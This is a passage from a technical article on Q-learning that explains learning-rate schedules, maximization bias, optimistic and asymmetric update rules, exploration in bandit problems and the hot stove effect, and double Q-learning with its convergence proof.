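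The polynomial bound has one term for noise and one for the starting error. When w is close to 1, the agent averages over many outcomes, so noise affects it little, but the starting error fades slowly. At w = 0.9, the starting-error term grows with the tenth power of the effective horizon. At w = 0.6, that power is only 2.5, but the noise term grows with a power of almost 7. Both powers are 5 at w = 0.8, and the number of samples then grows as 1/ε^2.5.

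Even-Dar and Mansour also ran simulations on problems with 10 and 100 states, and the best exponent was near 0.85, close to the 0.8 that the bound gives. A worst-case bound need not predict the best setting for any particular problem, so this agreement suggests that the bound describes the trade-off between noise and old error fairly well.

### Old luck at the roulette table

Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows this slow recovery together with maximization bias. After 100,000 rounds at a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning estimated the value of the losing bets at about 22.65 dollars each with a learning rate of 1/n, and about 9.60 dollars each with 1/n^0.8.

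These averages reflect errors in the estimates of all the bets, not just a few. Under the polynomial rate, all the estimates were between 9.58 and 9.64 dollars, and they were just as close together under the linear rate. Every bet leads back to the same state, so every target contains the same maximum, and one lucky bet raises the estimates of all the others.

A rough calculation shows how much of an early error can survive. Ignoring new noise, an error from the first round keeps about

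$$100{,}000^{-0.05}\approx 0.56$$

of its size under the linear rate. Under the polynomial rate it keeps about

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{0.05}{0.2}\big(100{,}000^{0.2}-1\big)\Big)=e^{-2.25}\approx 0.10.$$

If an identical first-round error fully explained both figures, the polynomial one would be about 4 dollars, less than a fifth of the linear one. It was 9.60 dollars, so some of the excess must have arisen later.

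Suppose that a bet on a single number wins in round 1, for a net gain of 35 dollars. The first learning rate is 1, so the agent now values that bet at 35 dollars. In round 2, the target for every bet includes 0.95 × 35 = 33.25 dollars. At a learning rate of 1/2, this raises all 170 estimates by about 16.60 dollars, of which 9.80 remain after 100,000 rounds. With the polynomial rate, the second update raises every estimate by 19.10 dollars, but only about 2.10 remain after the same number of rounds.

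If we assume that all bets share one wheel with 38 numbers, adding up the contributions of all rounds in this way gives roughly 24 dollars for the linear rate and 10 for the polynomial rate, both near the values van Hasselt measured. By these estimates, luck in the first ten rounds accounts for about 19 of the 24 dollars under the linear rate and about 5 of the 10 under the polynomial rate.

New bias contributes little by the end, even under the polynomial rate. The luckiest bet is then about 9 cents above the average bet, compared with about 4 cents under the linear rate. If that were the only source of error, the polynomial estimates would be less than a dollar. The rest of the 9.60 dollars comes from earlier rounds.

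The linear estimates were still falling after 100,000 rounds, but only by about a thousandth of a cent per round. Halving them would take on the order of 100 billion rounds. Double Q-learning converged much faster in the same game. The problem is familiar in practice. *ADDQ* (2025), which proposes an adaptive form of double Q-learning, describes early Q-values as "way too large" and notes that convergence can take millions of updates to become visible.

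### Letting the starting error fade

Speedy Q-learning changes the update to deal with outdated targets. A simpler approach is to leave the update unchanged and use larger learning rates. In the world without rewards, a rate of about c/t makes the starting error shrink roughly as t^(−c(1−γ)). Noise shrinks no faster than 1/√t, so c must be at least 1/(2(1−γ)) for the starting error to shrink as fast as the noise can. At γ = 0.9, c must be at least 5, but the linear rate has c = 1.

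Related algorithms need a similar condition. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) studies a method that learns the distribution of future rewards, not just their average. For learning rates of the form c/(t+t₀), the paper's proof requires c to exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. Above this threshold, each time the number of updates doubles, the learner makes enough progress to remove the error left over from the previous doubling. The offset t₀ keeps the first steps from being too large.

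For Q-learning, the discount factor gives a suitable c directly. The rescaled linear rate is 1/(1+(1−γ)t), which for large t is close to c/t with c = 1/(1−γ). Each update in the world without rewards then multiplies the error by

$$1-\frac{1-\gamma}{1+(1-\gamma)t}=\frac{1+(1-\gamma)(t-1)}{1+(1-\gamma)t}.$$

In the product of these factors, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the error after t updates is exactly 1/(1+(1−γ)t). At γ = 0.9, the error is one half after ten updates and about one hundredth after a thousand. At the roulette table's discount factor of 0.95, a five-thousandth of the error would remain after 100,000 rounds, compared with more than half under the linear rate.

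Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, proved that the starting error fades at this pace in synchronous Q-learning generally. He also tested how the number of rounds depends on the effective horizon, using a five-state problem with discount factors from 0.60 to 0.90. He counted the rounds until the error, averaged over 1,000 runs, fell below about 0.14. The count grew as the effective horizon to the power 4.03 under the rescaled linear rate and 4.07 under the polynomial rate with w = 0.75. These results fit the fourth power that his theory predicted for this problem, though the longest horizon tested was only ten steps.

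Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, worked with tasks that last exactly H steps and have no discounting. They used a learning rate of

$$\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

for the t-th update of a state-action pair. The first rate is 1, so the starting value disappears at once. After many updates, the estimate is a weighted average of past targets in which recent ones count for much more. With H = 10, the latest tenth of the targets gets about 69% of the weight, and the first half gets about 0.05%. A plain average would give them 10% and 50%.

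The choice of weights matters because the agent uses each estimate many times. If the estimate for the next state is too high at the i-th update, the error enters that update's target, which remains part of the current estimate after every later update. Under the linear rate, the target's weight is 1/i, then 1/(i+1), then 1/(i+2), and so on. These weights have an infinite sum, so the total influence of one early target has no limit. Under the rate of Jin and colleagues, the weights add up to 1 + 1/H, so passing an error back through all H steps can multiply its total influence by at most (1+1/H)^H, which is always less than 2.72. Combined with exploration bonuses, this rate let them avoid the exponential dependence on H found in earlier results.

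A third schedule starts with a high learning rate and reduces it linearly to zero. This schedule is common in training large neural networks, but its theory for Q-learning was missing before *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026), which analyses the rate η(1−t/n), where n is the planned length of the run. For most of the run, the rate is of the same order as its starting value, so the starting error fades exponentially in the number of updates. Under a polynomial rate, it fades exponentially only in t^(1−w), which is the fifth root of the number of updates when w = 0.8.

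The noise left at the end of the run is of order n^(−1/4). Under a polynomial rate it is of order n^(−w/2), which is smaller for every w above one half. The paper also considers reducing the rate along a steeper curve, η(1−t/n)^ν. A larger power ν brings the noise closer to n^(−1/2) but increases the constant factor. The best ν grows so slowly with n that the paper recommends a fixed value.

The paper's opening simulation exaggerates the advantage of the straight-line schedule. It compares that schedule, starting at 0.05, with a polynomial rate of 0.05/t^0.65, and the factor of 0.05 makes the polynomial schedule far slower than the usual 1/t^0.65. The proof also assumes that the greedy policy's mistakes matter very little once the estimates are close to Q\*. This holds when there is a clear gap between the best action and the others, but exact ties violate it. The analysis therefore leaves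 out problems like Li and colleagues' example with two identical actions, in which maximization bias is especially persistent.

### The price in noise

In the boat example, the faster schedules give noisier estimates. The middle column of the table below gives the share of the starting error that remains in the world without rewards at γ = 0.9. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate for deep water, whose targets contain no other estimates because fishing ends the day.

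| Learning rate | Starting error left after 10,000 updates | Standard deviation after 10,000 catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 37% | 0.05 |
| 1/t^0.8 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 1/(1+0.1t) | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 × (1 − t/10,000) | practically none | 0.19 |
| 0.1 throughout | practically none | 1.1 |

Switching from the linear to the rescaled linear rate makes the estimate about 2.3 times as noisy and the old error about 370 times smaller. This is usually worthwhile when targets depend on other estimates. The added noise grows with the horizon, because a longer horizon requires a higher rescaled rate. At γ = 0.99, the same change makes the estimate about seven times as noisy. Jin and colleagues' schedule similarly produces a weighted average whose variance can be up to 2H times that of a plain average.

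More noise also increases maximization bias, so a faster schedule removes old bias sooner but adds more new bias. At the end of the roulette experiment, the gap between the luckiest bet's estimate and the others was about twice as large under the polynomial rate as under the linear one, but the estimates overall were less than half as high.

The straight-line schedule also requires the agent to know in advance how long it will learn. If it stopped halfway through the 10,000 catches, its learning rate would still be 0.05 and the standard deviation would be about 0.8 instead of 0.19. If it continued past the last catch, the rate would be zero and it would learn nothing more. The 2026 analysis proposes reducing the noise by averaging the last batch of estimates, which did better in its simulations than averaging over the entire run.

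### Rules that never lower an estimate

In all of these schedules, a disappointing outcome lowers the estimate as readily as a good one raises it. Some algorithms are deliberately designed to be asymmetric. The best known came from research on teams of agents that share a reward but cannot see one another's actions, so a low reward may be due to a partner's action.

In *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) proposed that each agent assume its partners will learn to choose the best actions. Their method, distributed Q-learning, raises an estimate when the target is higher and leaves it unchanged when the target is lower. With a rule for choosing among equally good options, it provably finds the best joint policy in a deterministic environment.

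Suppose the boat's crew can also haul a heavy net, and the agent has tried this ten times. It got 10 once and 0 nine times. Fishing in near water always pays 4. There are two possible explanations for this record:

- Hauling always pays 10 if a partner pulls too, and always 0 otherwise. The partner was still learning and pulled only once. The net is worth 10 to a team that cooperates, and the nine zeros say nothing about its value.
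- The net comes up full with probability 0.1, whatever the partner does. It is worth 1 on average, and the single 10 was luck.

An agent that never lowers its estimates values the net at 10 in both cases. This is right under the first explanation. Under the second, the agent hauls the net every day for an average reward of 1 when it could get 4. More experience cannot correct the mistake, because the nine zeros in every ten hauls don't change its estimate. An agent that uses an ordinary average values the net at 1 in both cases, so it may give up on the net before its partner has learned to pull.

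The same reasoning applies to a single agent in a deterministic world. If an action once led to a high return and later to a low one, the agent must have followed it with worse actions the second time. It can get the high return again by repeating the successful sequence. In a stochastic world, the high return may have been due to chance, so repeating the sequence may not produce it again.

A compromise is to lower estimates slowly. In 2007, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, introduced a method with two learning rates, α for increases and a smaller β for decreases. For a gamble that pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, the average increase and the average decrease balance when

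$$p\,\alpha\,(10-Q)=(1-p)\,\beta\,Q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{10\,p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha+(1-p)\,\beta}.$$

With their settings for simple games, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the estimate for the lucky net averages about 5.3, which is below 10 but still above the 4 from near water, so the agent keeps making the wrong choice. Setting β equal to α gives the correct value of 1, and setting β to 0 gives Lauer and Riedmiller's rule.

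Experiments with two agents show both the benefit and the harm. In the climbing game, each agent picks one of three actions, and the best pair brings heavy penalties if only one agent plays its part. With a partner who acts at random, an agent's average reward is −6.33 for its action in the best pair and 1.67 for the safest action. In the 2007 experiments, ordinary Q-learning found the best pair in 12.1% of 3,000 runs, distributed Q-learning in 95.8% and hysteretic Q-learning in 99.5%.

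A later survey by the same researchers, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), added chance to the game. At first, only one inferior pair of actions had a random reward, which was high or low with equal probability and averaged 7. The success rate of distributed Q-learning fell from 100% in the survey's deterministic version to 7%. Hysteretic Q-learning still succeeded in 82% of runs, but it never succeeded when every pair of actions had random rewards. The survey also describes lenient learners, which ignore low rewards at first and give them more weight the more often they have tried an action. This limits the lasting harm from early luck, but the researchers found the method difficult to tune.

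Episodic control applies the rule of keeping the best outcome to whole episodes. It does not bootstrap. After an episode ends, the agent adds up the discounted rewards G that followed each action and compares the total with its table. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the update as

$$Q^{\mathrm{ec}}(s,a)\leftarrow\max\{G,\;Q^{\mathrm{ec}}(s,a)\},$$

with G itself as the first entry. One good episode is therefore enough for the agent to try to repeat it, which makes learning fast. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) acknowledges that following such a table would produce strongly risk-seeking behaviour in stochastic environments. Its authors also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this did worse in preliminary experiments.

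*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) tested the problem by adding normally distributed noise to the rewards in Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An agent that stored its best returns learned quickly but never solved the task. A memory that averaged returns converged to the true value of the starting state.

With this kind of noise, an agent that remembers only its best return overestimates more as it gains experience. The highest of 100 normally distributed errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. Ordinary Q-learning does move towards the true value, though it can take an impractically long time to unlearn an early error.

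## How early results decide which actions are tried again

Outside the idealised setting of synchronous updating, an agent has to choose which action to try, and it uses its current estimates to do so. Each outcome changes only the estimate of the action that produced it, so an early error can keep the agent from trying an action again and seeing the outcomes that would correct the error.

### One safe action and one risky one

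Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions in a single state. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky one gives either 1 or 0. The agent tries each once, then always takes the action with the higher average reward so far, or the risky one if they are tied. So it stays with the risky action as long as that action has given 1 at least as often as 0.

If the risky action wins 40% of the time, it is worth 0.4, which is 0.1 less than the safe action, so the agent should avoid it. Suppose the first try wins, which puts wins one ahead of losses, and the agent stops choosing the action once wins are one behind. Each try lowers the lead by 0.2 on average, so the agent stops after an average of 10 further tries. Over those tries, it expects to earn a total of 1 less than it would have from the safe action.

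If the risky action wins 60% of the time, the agent should always take it. But if it loses on the first try, its average is 0 and the agent never returns to it, earning 0.1 less per round on average from then on. Even if the action wins first, its losses later outnumber its wins with probability (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, and the agent then abandons it. The agent therefore abandons the better action in 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9, or two thirds, of all runs. When the agent overestimates an action, it keeps trying it and corrects the estimate, losing some reward in the process, but an underestimate can be permanent because the agent stops trying the action.

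Problems like this, with repeated choices and no changing state, are called bandit problems. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a purely greedy agent can get stuck forever. They assume the agent knows a finite list of possible worlds, each with an average reward for every action. The agent is at risk if the list contains what they call a decoy, a world whose best action is not the best one in reality but has the same average reward in both.

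In the example, a world where the risky action wins 40% of the time is a decoy for the world where it wins 60%. The safe action gives 0.5 in both, so the agent could take it a million times without learning which world it is in. If the agent knew that the two actions' average rewards added up to 1.1, it could work out from the safe action's 0.5 that the risky one was worth 0.6, and greedy choice would succeed. Slivkins and colleagues prove that when there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each action, it gets stuck with some positive probability, though that probability may be very small.

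### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study how people and organisations learn call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against risky and novel options. A learner can therefore appear to dislike risk even if it has no preference against it.

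The two-action example shows this most clearly when the risky action wins exactly half the time. Both actions are then worth 0.5, yet the agent eventually abandons the risky one with probability 1. It can't make the opposite mistake of abandoning the safe action after bad luck, because the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation makes learners more willing to take risks. In the example, a constant learning rate of 0.1 makes the agent less willing to take them. Seven losses in a row push any estimate below 0.5, so the agent eventually abandons even an action that wins 60% of the time. With a plain average, it keeps that action in a third of runs. A high learning rate helps the agent forget old errors, but it also means that a short losing streak can make the agent stop trying an action and learning about it. Denrell and March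 note that slower adaptation has a drawback too, because the learner persists longer with poor options.

Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a learner takes fewer samples of an option it considers inferior instead of avoiding it completely. Most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's expected value in this setting.

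### Each estimate too low, the highest too high

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version for plain averages under two conditions:

- If the agent picks an option, it would also have picked it had that option's average been higher and everything else the same.
- If the agent does not pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

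Greedy and epsilon-greedy choice meet both conditions, so at any round fixed in advance, the expected average of each option's results is at most its true mean. It is strictly lower whenever the option's own results affect how often the agent samples it. This happens because the agent samples an option more after a lucky start, which brings the average back down towards the true mean, but less after an unlucky start, so the average stays low.

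Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. For an option with true mean μ, sampled N times with average result μ̂,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The expected total reward from the option is its true mean μ times the expected value of N, the number of samples, so the total is not biased. Dividing the total by N introduces the bias. If the sample average tends to be higher when N is larger, the covariance between them is positive and the sample average is too low in expectation.

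This can occur in the same data as the upward bias of the maximum, although the two seem contradictory. Nie and colleagues analyse an agent that samples two options once each, then resamples the one with the higher result, or option 1 if they tie. Suppose each option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The table gives the expected averages after the third sample for each of the four equally likely pairs of first results.

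| First results | Third sample | Average of option 1 | Average of option 2 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | Option 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the four rows | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Both options are worth 0.5. The average for an option named in advance is biased down by about 0.06, while the higher of the two averages is biased up by about 0.19. For this reason, Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading.

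The downward bias can outweigh the upward one. The earlier proof that the highest estimate is too high on average assumed unbiased estimates, but selective sampling biases them. In the example with a risky action worth 0.6, the highest estimate averages 0.8 after one try of each action. In the long run it is 0.5 in the two thirds of runs where the agent has given up on the risky action and 0.6 in the rest, for an average of 0.53. This underestimates Q\*, although the agent values its current greedy policy correctly. *ADDQ* derives a lower bound on overestimation for agents that explore enough, but the proof treats the number of visits to each action as fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover an agent whose visits depend on earlier outcomes.

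Removing bias from the estimates is not enough to solve the problem. In one method that Nie and colleagues tested, the agent takes two samples at each choice, one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. This makes the estimates unbiased, but after 1,000 rounds of greedy choice between two options, their mean squared error was only about a tenth lower. The agent still had very little data on the option it had dropped.

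### When the next state is overvalued too

In a bandit problem, a disappointing reward immediately lowers the estimate of an overvalued action. With bootstrapping, the agent can keep trying the action and see little evidence that it is overvalued, because the target includes the estimated value of the next state.

Suppose ten of the twenty deep spots in the earlier example paid 10 on the first try. As long as one spot still averages 10, the target for sailing averages 7.2 instead of the true 3.6. Each of the ten lucky spots takes two more tries on average to pay 0 for the first time, so the highest estimate stays at 10 for about 20 more visits. With storms on a fifth of all days, those visits take about 25 sailings. If dock work paid 4 instead of 3, the agent would earn 0.4 less per sailing than at the dock, or about 10 less in total, before the target began to fall.

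Bootstrapping can also make an action look bad before the agent has seen what it leads to. After the boat's first trip in the opening example, the estimate for sailing was still 0, because the table had no value yet for the fishing ground. A greedy agent that had already learned that dock work pays 3 would never sail again, even after a first catch of 10.

### Making the agent try again

Epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest remedy. Suppose the agent chooses at random between two actions in 10% of rounds, so it tries an abandoned risky action about once every 20 rounds. If that action wins 60% of the time but lost on its first try, it needs five more tries on average for its wins to equal its losses, so the agent returns to it after about 100 rounds. But the agent also keeps taking the worse action in 5% of rounds, even when its estimates are right.

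Random actions work much less well if the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct choices. Jin and colleagues give a lower bound for epsilon-greedy Q-learning that starts with estimates of zero, in tasks with A actions and H steps per episode. In the worst case, the agent loses reward at a roughly constant rate until it has taken on the order of A^(H/2) steps, which is about a million for four actions and twenty steps per episode.

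High initial values make the agent try every action before it settles on one. But under the linear rate, the first update erases the initial value, so the agent must give that value more weight. Suppose the agent starts by counting ten imaginary wins for the risky action. If that action wins 60% of the time, the agent abandons it in 1.2% of runs instead of 67%. If it wins only 40% of the time, the agent tries it 55 times on average instead of 5, and loses 5.5 in reward instead of 0.5. Denrell and March describe this trade-off.

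Initial values can be optimistic by accident, for example when all estimates start at zero but the true values are negative. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that this slowed learning in one experiment, because the agent seldom chose actions whose estimates had become negative.

A confidence bonus is added to each action's estimate and shrinks each time the agent tries that action. The agent takes the action with the highest total. A simple version for bandits is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of tries and δ sets how cautious the agent is about giving up on an action. At δ = 0.1, the bonus is 2.15 after one try, so one loss no longer rules out the risky action. It would take 19 losses in a row to bring its total below 0.5.

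In tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues also add the bonus to the target. Uncertainty about a later action then raises the estimates of the earlier actions that lead to it, so the agent is more likely to go back and try the later action. Their estimates start at H, the highest possible total reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, the total reward lost over T steps grows as √T, which is the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether methods like Q-learning, which don't store a model of the environment, can match the best possible sample complexity in every regime.

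### Delayed Q-learning

Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined high initial values with averaging over large batches. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts every estimate at 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value. The agent always acts greedily. Once it has tried an action in a state m times, it computes

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_b Q(s'_i,b)\Big)+\varepsilon_1,$$

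where r_i and s′_i are the reward and next state on the i-th of those tries, the estimates are those at the time of the try, and ε₁ is a small bonus. It adopts the result only if this lowers the estimate by at least ε₁. Otherwise the estimate stays as it is. If no estimate in the table has changed since the previous attempt for that pair, the agent stops collecting samples for it until one does.

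The algorithm never raises an estimate, whereas Lauer and Riedmiller's rule for cooperating agents never lowers one. One unlucky result can't make the agent abandon an action, because the agent changes an action's estimate only after m results. With high probability, all estimates stay at or above Q\*.

The proof that the algorithm learns efficiently relies on this optimism. An estimate may stay too high if it is consistent with the equally inflated estimates of the states that follow. If the agent is likely to reach an action whose estimate is clearly inconsistent with those that follow, it will soon have reason to lower that estimate, and this can happen only a limited number of times. If the agent is unlikely to reach such an action, its estimates nearly match the value of its current policy. Since they are also at least as high as Q\*, that policy must be close to optimal. Strehl and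 Li conclude that, apart from logarithmic factors, the agent acts worse than ε-optimally on at most about SA/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) steps.

Delayed Q-learning's guarantee requires many tries before each attempted update. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε₁ = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula for m gives about 54,000. Jin and colleagues calculate that the reward lost by Delayed Q-learning grows as T^(4/5), much faster than the √T of their own method.

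### Optimism and overestimation

Optimistic methods inflate estimates on purpose, mainly for actions the agent has seldom tried. Van Hasselt notes that Q-learning's overestimation can persist even for actions the agent has tried many times. In roulette, the initial estimate of 0 was optimistic because no bet is worth more than that, yet Q-learning's estimates were far higher after 100,000 rounds. An agent can use double Q-learning to correct this bias and still start with high initial values.

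Van Hasselt also points out that choosing actions greedily can reduce overestimation, because the agent selects overvalued actions more often and so gathers evidence against them. Delayed Q-learning can still overestimate. Its guarantee covers how well the agent acts, not how accurate its estimates are.

Many newer methods instead deliberately lower uncertain estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) does this with one component that chooses actions and another that values them. It reduces each target according to how uncertain the one-step return is, and bootstrapping passes the reductions back to earlier actions. In a navigation task where the direct path was best on average but crossed a danger zone, stronger pessimism made the agent more averse to risk, though this result comes from only one run per setting. Correcting for overestimation can therefore add to the risk avoidance that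 the hot stove effect already produces.

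## Double Q-learning: choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010. Unlike a pessimistic method, it does not require choosing how far to lower an uncertain estimate. The agent divides its experience between two tables, finds the best-looking action in one and reads that action's value from the other. If an action looks best in the first table only because of lucky outcomes, the second will usually give it an ordinary value, because its estimates come from different outcomes.

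### The double estimator

Suppose, as before, that a state has m actions with true values q(1), …, q(m). We split each action's samples at random into two halves, A and B, and average each half. This gives every action two independent, unbiased estimates, Q_A(a) and Q_B(a). The single estimator averages all of each action's samples and takes the highest of these averages. The double estimator selects the action a\* with the highest average in half A and takes that action's average in half B, Q_B(a\*).

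Van Hasselt's Lemma 1 states that the double estimator never exceeds the highest true value on average. To prove it, suppose half A is already known. This determines a\*, but half B is still fresh evidence about that action, so Q_B(a\*) averages q(a\*). Averaging over everything half A might have contained gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_B(a^*)\big]=\sum_a P(a^*=a)\,q(a)\;\le\;\max_a q(a).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. It equals the highest only if a\*, the action chosen using half A, is always one of the best actions. Otherwise, the double estimator is too low on average.

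The sum is also the expected true value of the action the agent picks with half A, so the double estimator is unbiased for the value of that choice. On average it falls below Q\* because noisy evidence sometimes leads the agent to pick a worse action.

At the fishing ground, suppose each half contains one catch from deep water, which pays 10 or 0, and one from near water, which always pays 4. The four possible pairs of deep-water catches are equally likely:

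| Deep catch in half A | Deep catch in half B | Double estimator | Single estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | | 4.5 | 6 |

The better action is worth 5, so the single estimator is too high by 1 and the double estimator too low by 0.5.

The proof depends on the two halves being independent. Independence is hard to achieve with neural networks, and Double DQN, the best-known neural version, only partly removes the bias, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Van Hasselt knew of no earlier discussion of the double estimator, but Ren, Zhu and colleagues trace it to a 1974 work by Stone in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021). They compare the method to cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

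### Which bias is larger

A fair comparison gives both methods the same data. Take two options whose half-sample averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The single estimator uses all the samples, so its averages have a standard deviation of only 1/√2. Let the true values be d and 0, with d at least 0. Then the expected values are

$$\text{single: } d\,\Phi(d)+\varphi(d),\qquad \text{double: } d\,\Phi\!\big(d/\sqrt2\big),$$

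where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a result below x. The second formula is the probability that half A favours the better option, multiplied by what that option is worth.

| True values | Single estimator | Its bias | Double estimator | Its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
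| 1 and 0 | 1.08 | +0.08 | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| 2 and 0 | 2.01 | +0.01 | 1.84 | −0.16 |

When the options are equally good, no choice can be wrong, and the double estimator is unbiased. The single and double estimators have equally large biases, in opposite directions, at a gap of about 0.53. At a gap of 1, the double estimator's bias is three times as large as the single estimator's. The worse option then looks better 24% of the time in half A, but only 16% of the time in all the data.

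The double estimator is also noisier, because it estimates the value from only half the samples. When both options are worth 0, its mean squared error is 1, compared with 0.5 for the single estimator. When the options' values differ by 1, the errors are 1.24 and 0.42, respectively. Swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two results reduces the noise but does not change the bias.

The double estimator therefore helps most where the single estimator's bias shrinks most slowly. With twenty deep spots all worth 5, the single estimator is 0.93 too high after a hundred catches in each, while the double estimator has no bias. With only one deep spot and near water, the single estimator is 0.004 too high after a hundred catches in each place, while the double estimator is about 0.08 too low. Later methods mix the two estimators to balance these errors.

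### The algorithm

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the next state. The agent keeps tables Q_A and Q_B and repeats these steps:

1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables. Van Hasselt's agents averaged the two estimates for each action and explored epsilon-greedily.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Flip a fair coin to decide which table to update.
4. For table A, find the action a\* with the highest value of Q_A(s′,·), and update
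$$Q_A(s,a)\leftarrow Q_A(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q_B(s',a^*)-Q_A(s,a)\big].$$
5. For table B, find the action b\* with the highest value of Q_B(s′,·), and update
$$Q_B(s,a)\leftarrow Q_B(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q_A(s',b^*)-Q_B(s,a)\big].$$
6. Continue from s′.

Q-learning would use Q_A(s′,a\*) in step 4, which is the highest value in table A. Double Q-learning replaces this one number.

Suppose the boat has just reached the fishing ground. Table A lists deep water at 10 and near water at 4, while table B lists them at 0 and 4. If the coin picks table A, the agent chooses deep water using table A and takes its value from table B, so the target for sailing is 0. If the coin picks table B, the agent chooses near water using table B and takes its value of 4 from table A, so the target is 3.6. Averaged over all possible first catches, and including storms, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.24.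 Q-learning's target averages 4.32 over the same catches, and the true value is 3.6.

Double Q-learning doubles the memory but not the work per step, since the agent updates only one table at a time. Each table learns from about half the experience, but van Hasselt argues that the method is no less data-efficient than Q-learning because the agent can use both tables to choose its actions.

Lemma 1 applies only approximately to the two tables. In a task where the agent returns to the same states, each table contains values taken from the other, so their errors are no longer independent. The estimates may also be biased before the agent compares them, because it tries an action less often after poor early results. The lemma explains why double Q-learning tends to underestimate, but it doesn't guarantee that every estimate will be too low on average.

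### Why both tables converge to Q*

Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to Q\* under nearly the same conditions as Q-learning, with the addition that each table must receive infinitely many updates. The proof begins by rewriting the target for table A as

$$\Big[r+\gamma\max_b Q_A(s',b)\Big]+\gamma\Big[Q_B(s',a^*)-Q_A(s',a^*)\Big].$$

The first bracket is Q-learning's target for table A alone, which is known to move the table towards Q\*. The second is the difference between the two tables for one action. If that difference shrinks to zero for every state and action, table A follows ordinary Q-learning with an added error that also shrinks to zero, so it converges to Q\*.

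It remains to show that the tables approach each other. Let G(s,a) be Q_B(s,a) − Q_A(s,a). The coin is equally likely to pick either table, so the average change in G(s,a) is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\gamma\big(Q_A(s',b^*)-Q_B(s',a^*)\big)-G(s,a)\Big].$$

The reward cancels because it is equally likely to go into either table. Suppose Q_A(s′,b\*) is the larger of the two values in the inner bracket. Since a\* is the best action in table A, Q_A(s′,a\*) is at least as large as Q_A(s′,b\*). The inner bracket is therefore at most Q_A(s′,a\*) − Q_B(s′,a\*), the difference between the tables for a single action. The same argument, with the tables swapped, covers the case where Q_B(s′,a\*) is larger. On average, each update moves G(s,a) towards a number no larger than γ times the largest difference between the tables. Repeated updates shrink that largest difference to zero, and the falling learning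 rates average out the noise.

The coin flip that decides which table to update must not depend on the outcome. If the agent recorded good catches in table A and bad ones in table B, their estimates would never match.

The proof does not show how fast double Q-learning converges, and old errors can still fade slowly. In the example with one action and no rewards, each table's target is γ times the other table's estimate. If both tables start at 1 and use the linear learning rate, the error fades about as slowly as in Q-learning. Double Q-learning did so well in roulette partly because its tables started at 0, close to the true values, and it kept early lucky outcomes from inflating the estimates.

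### Better choices without better values

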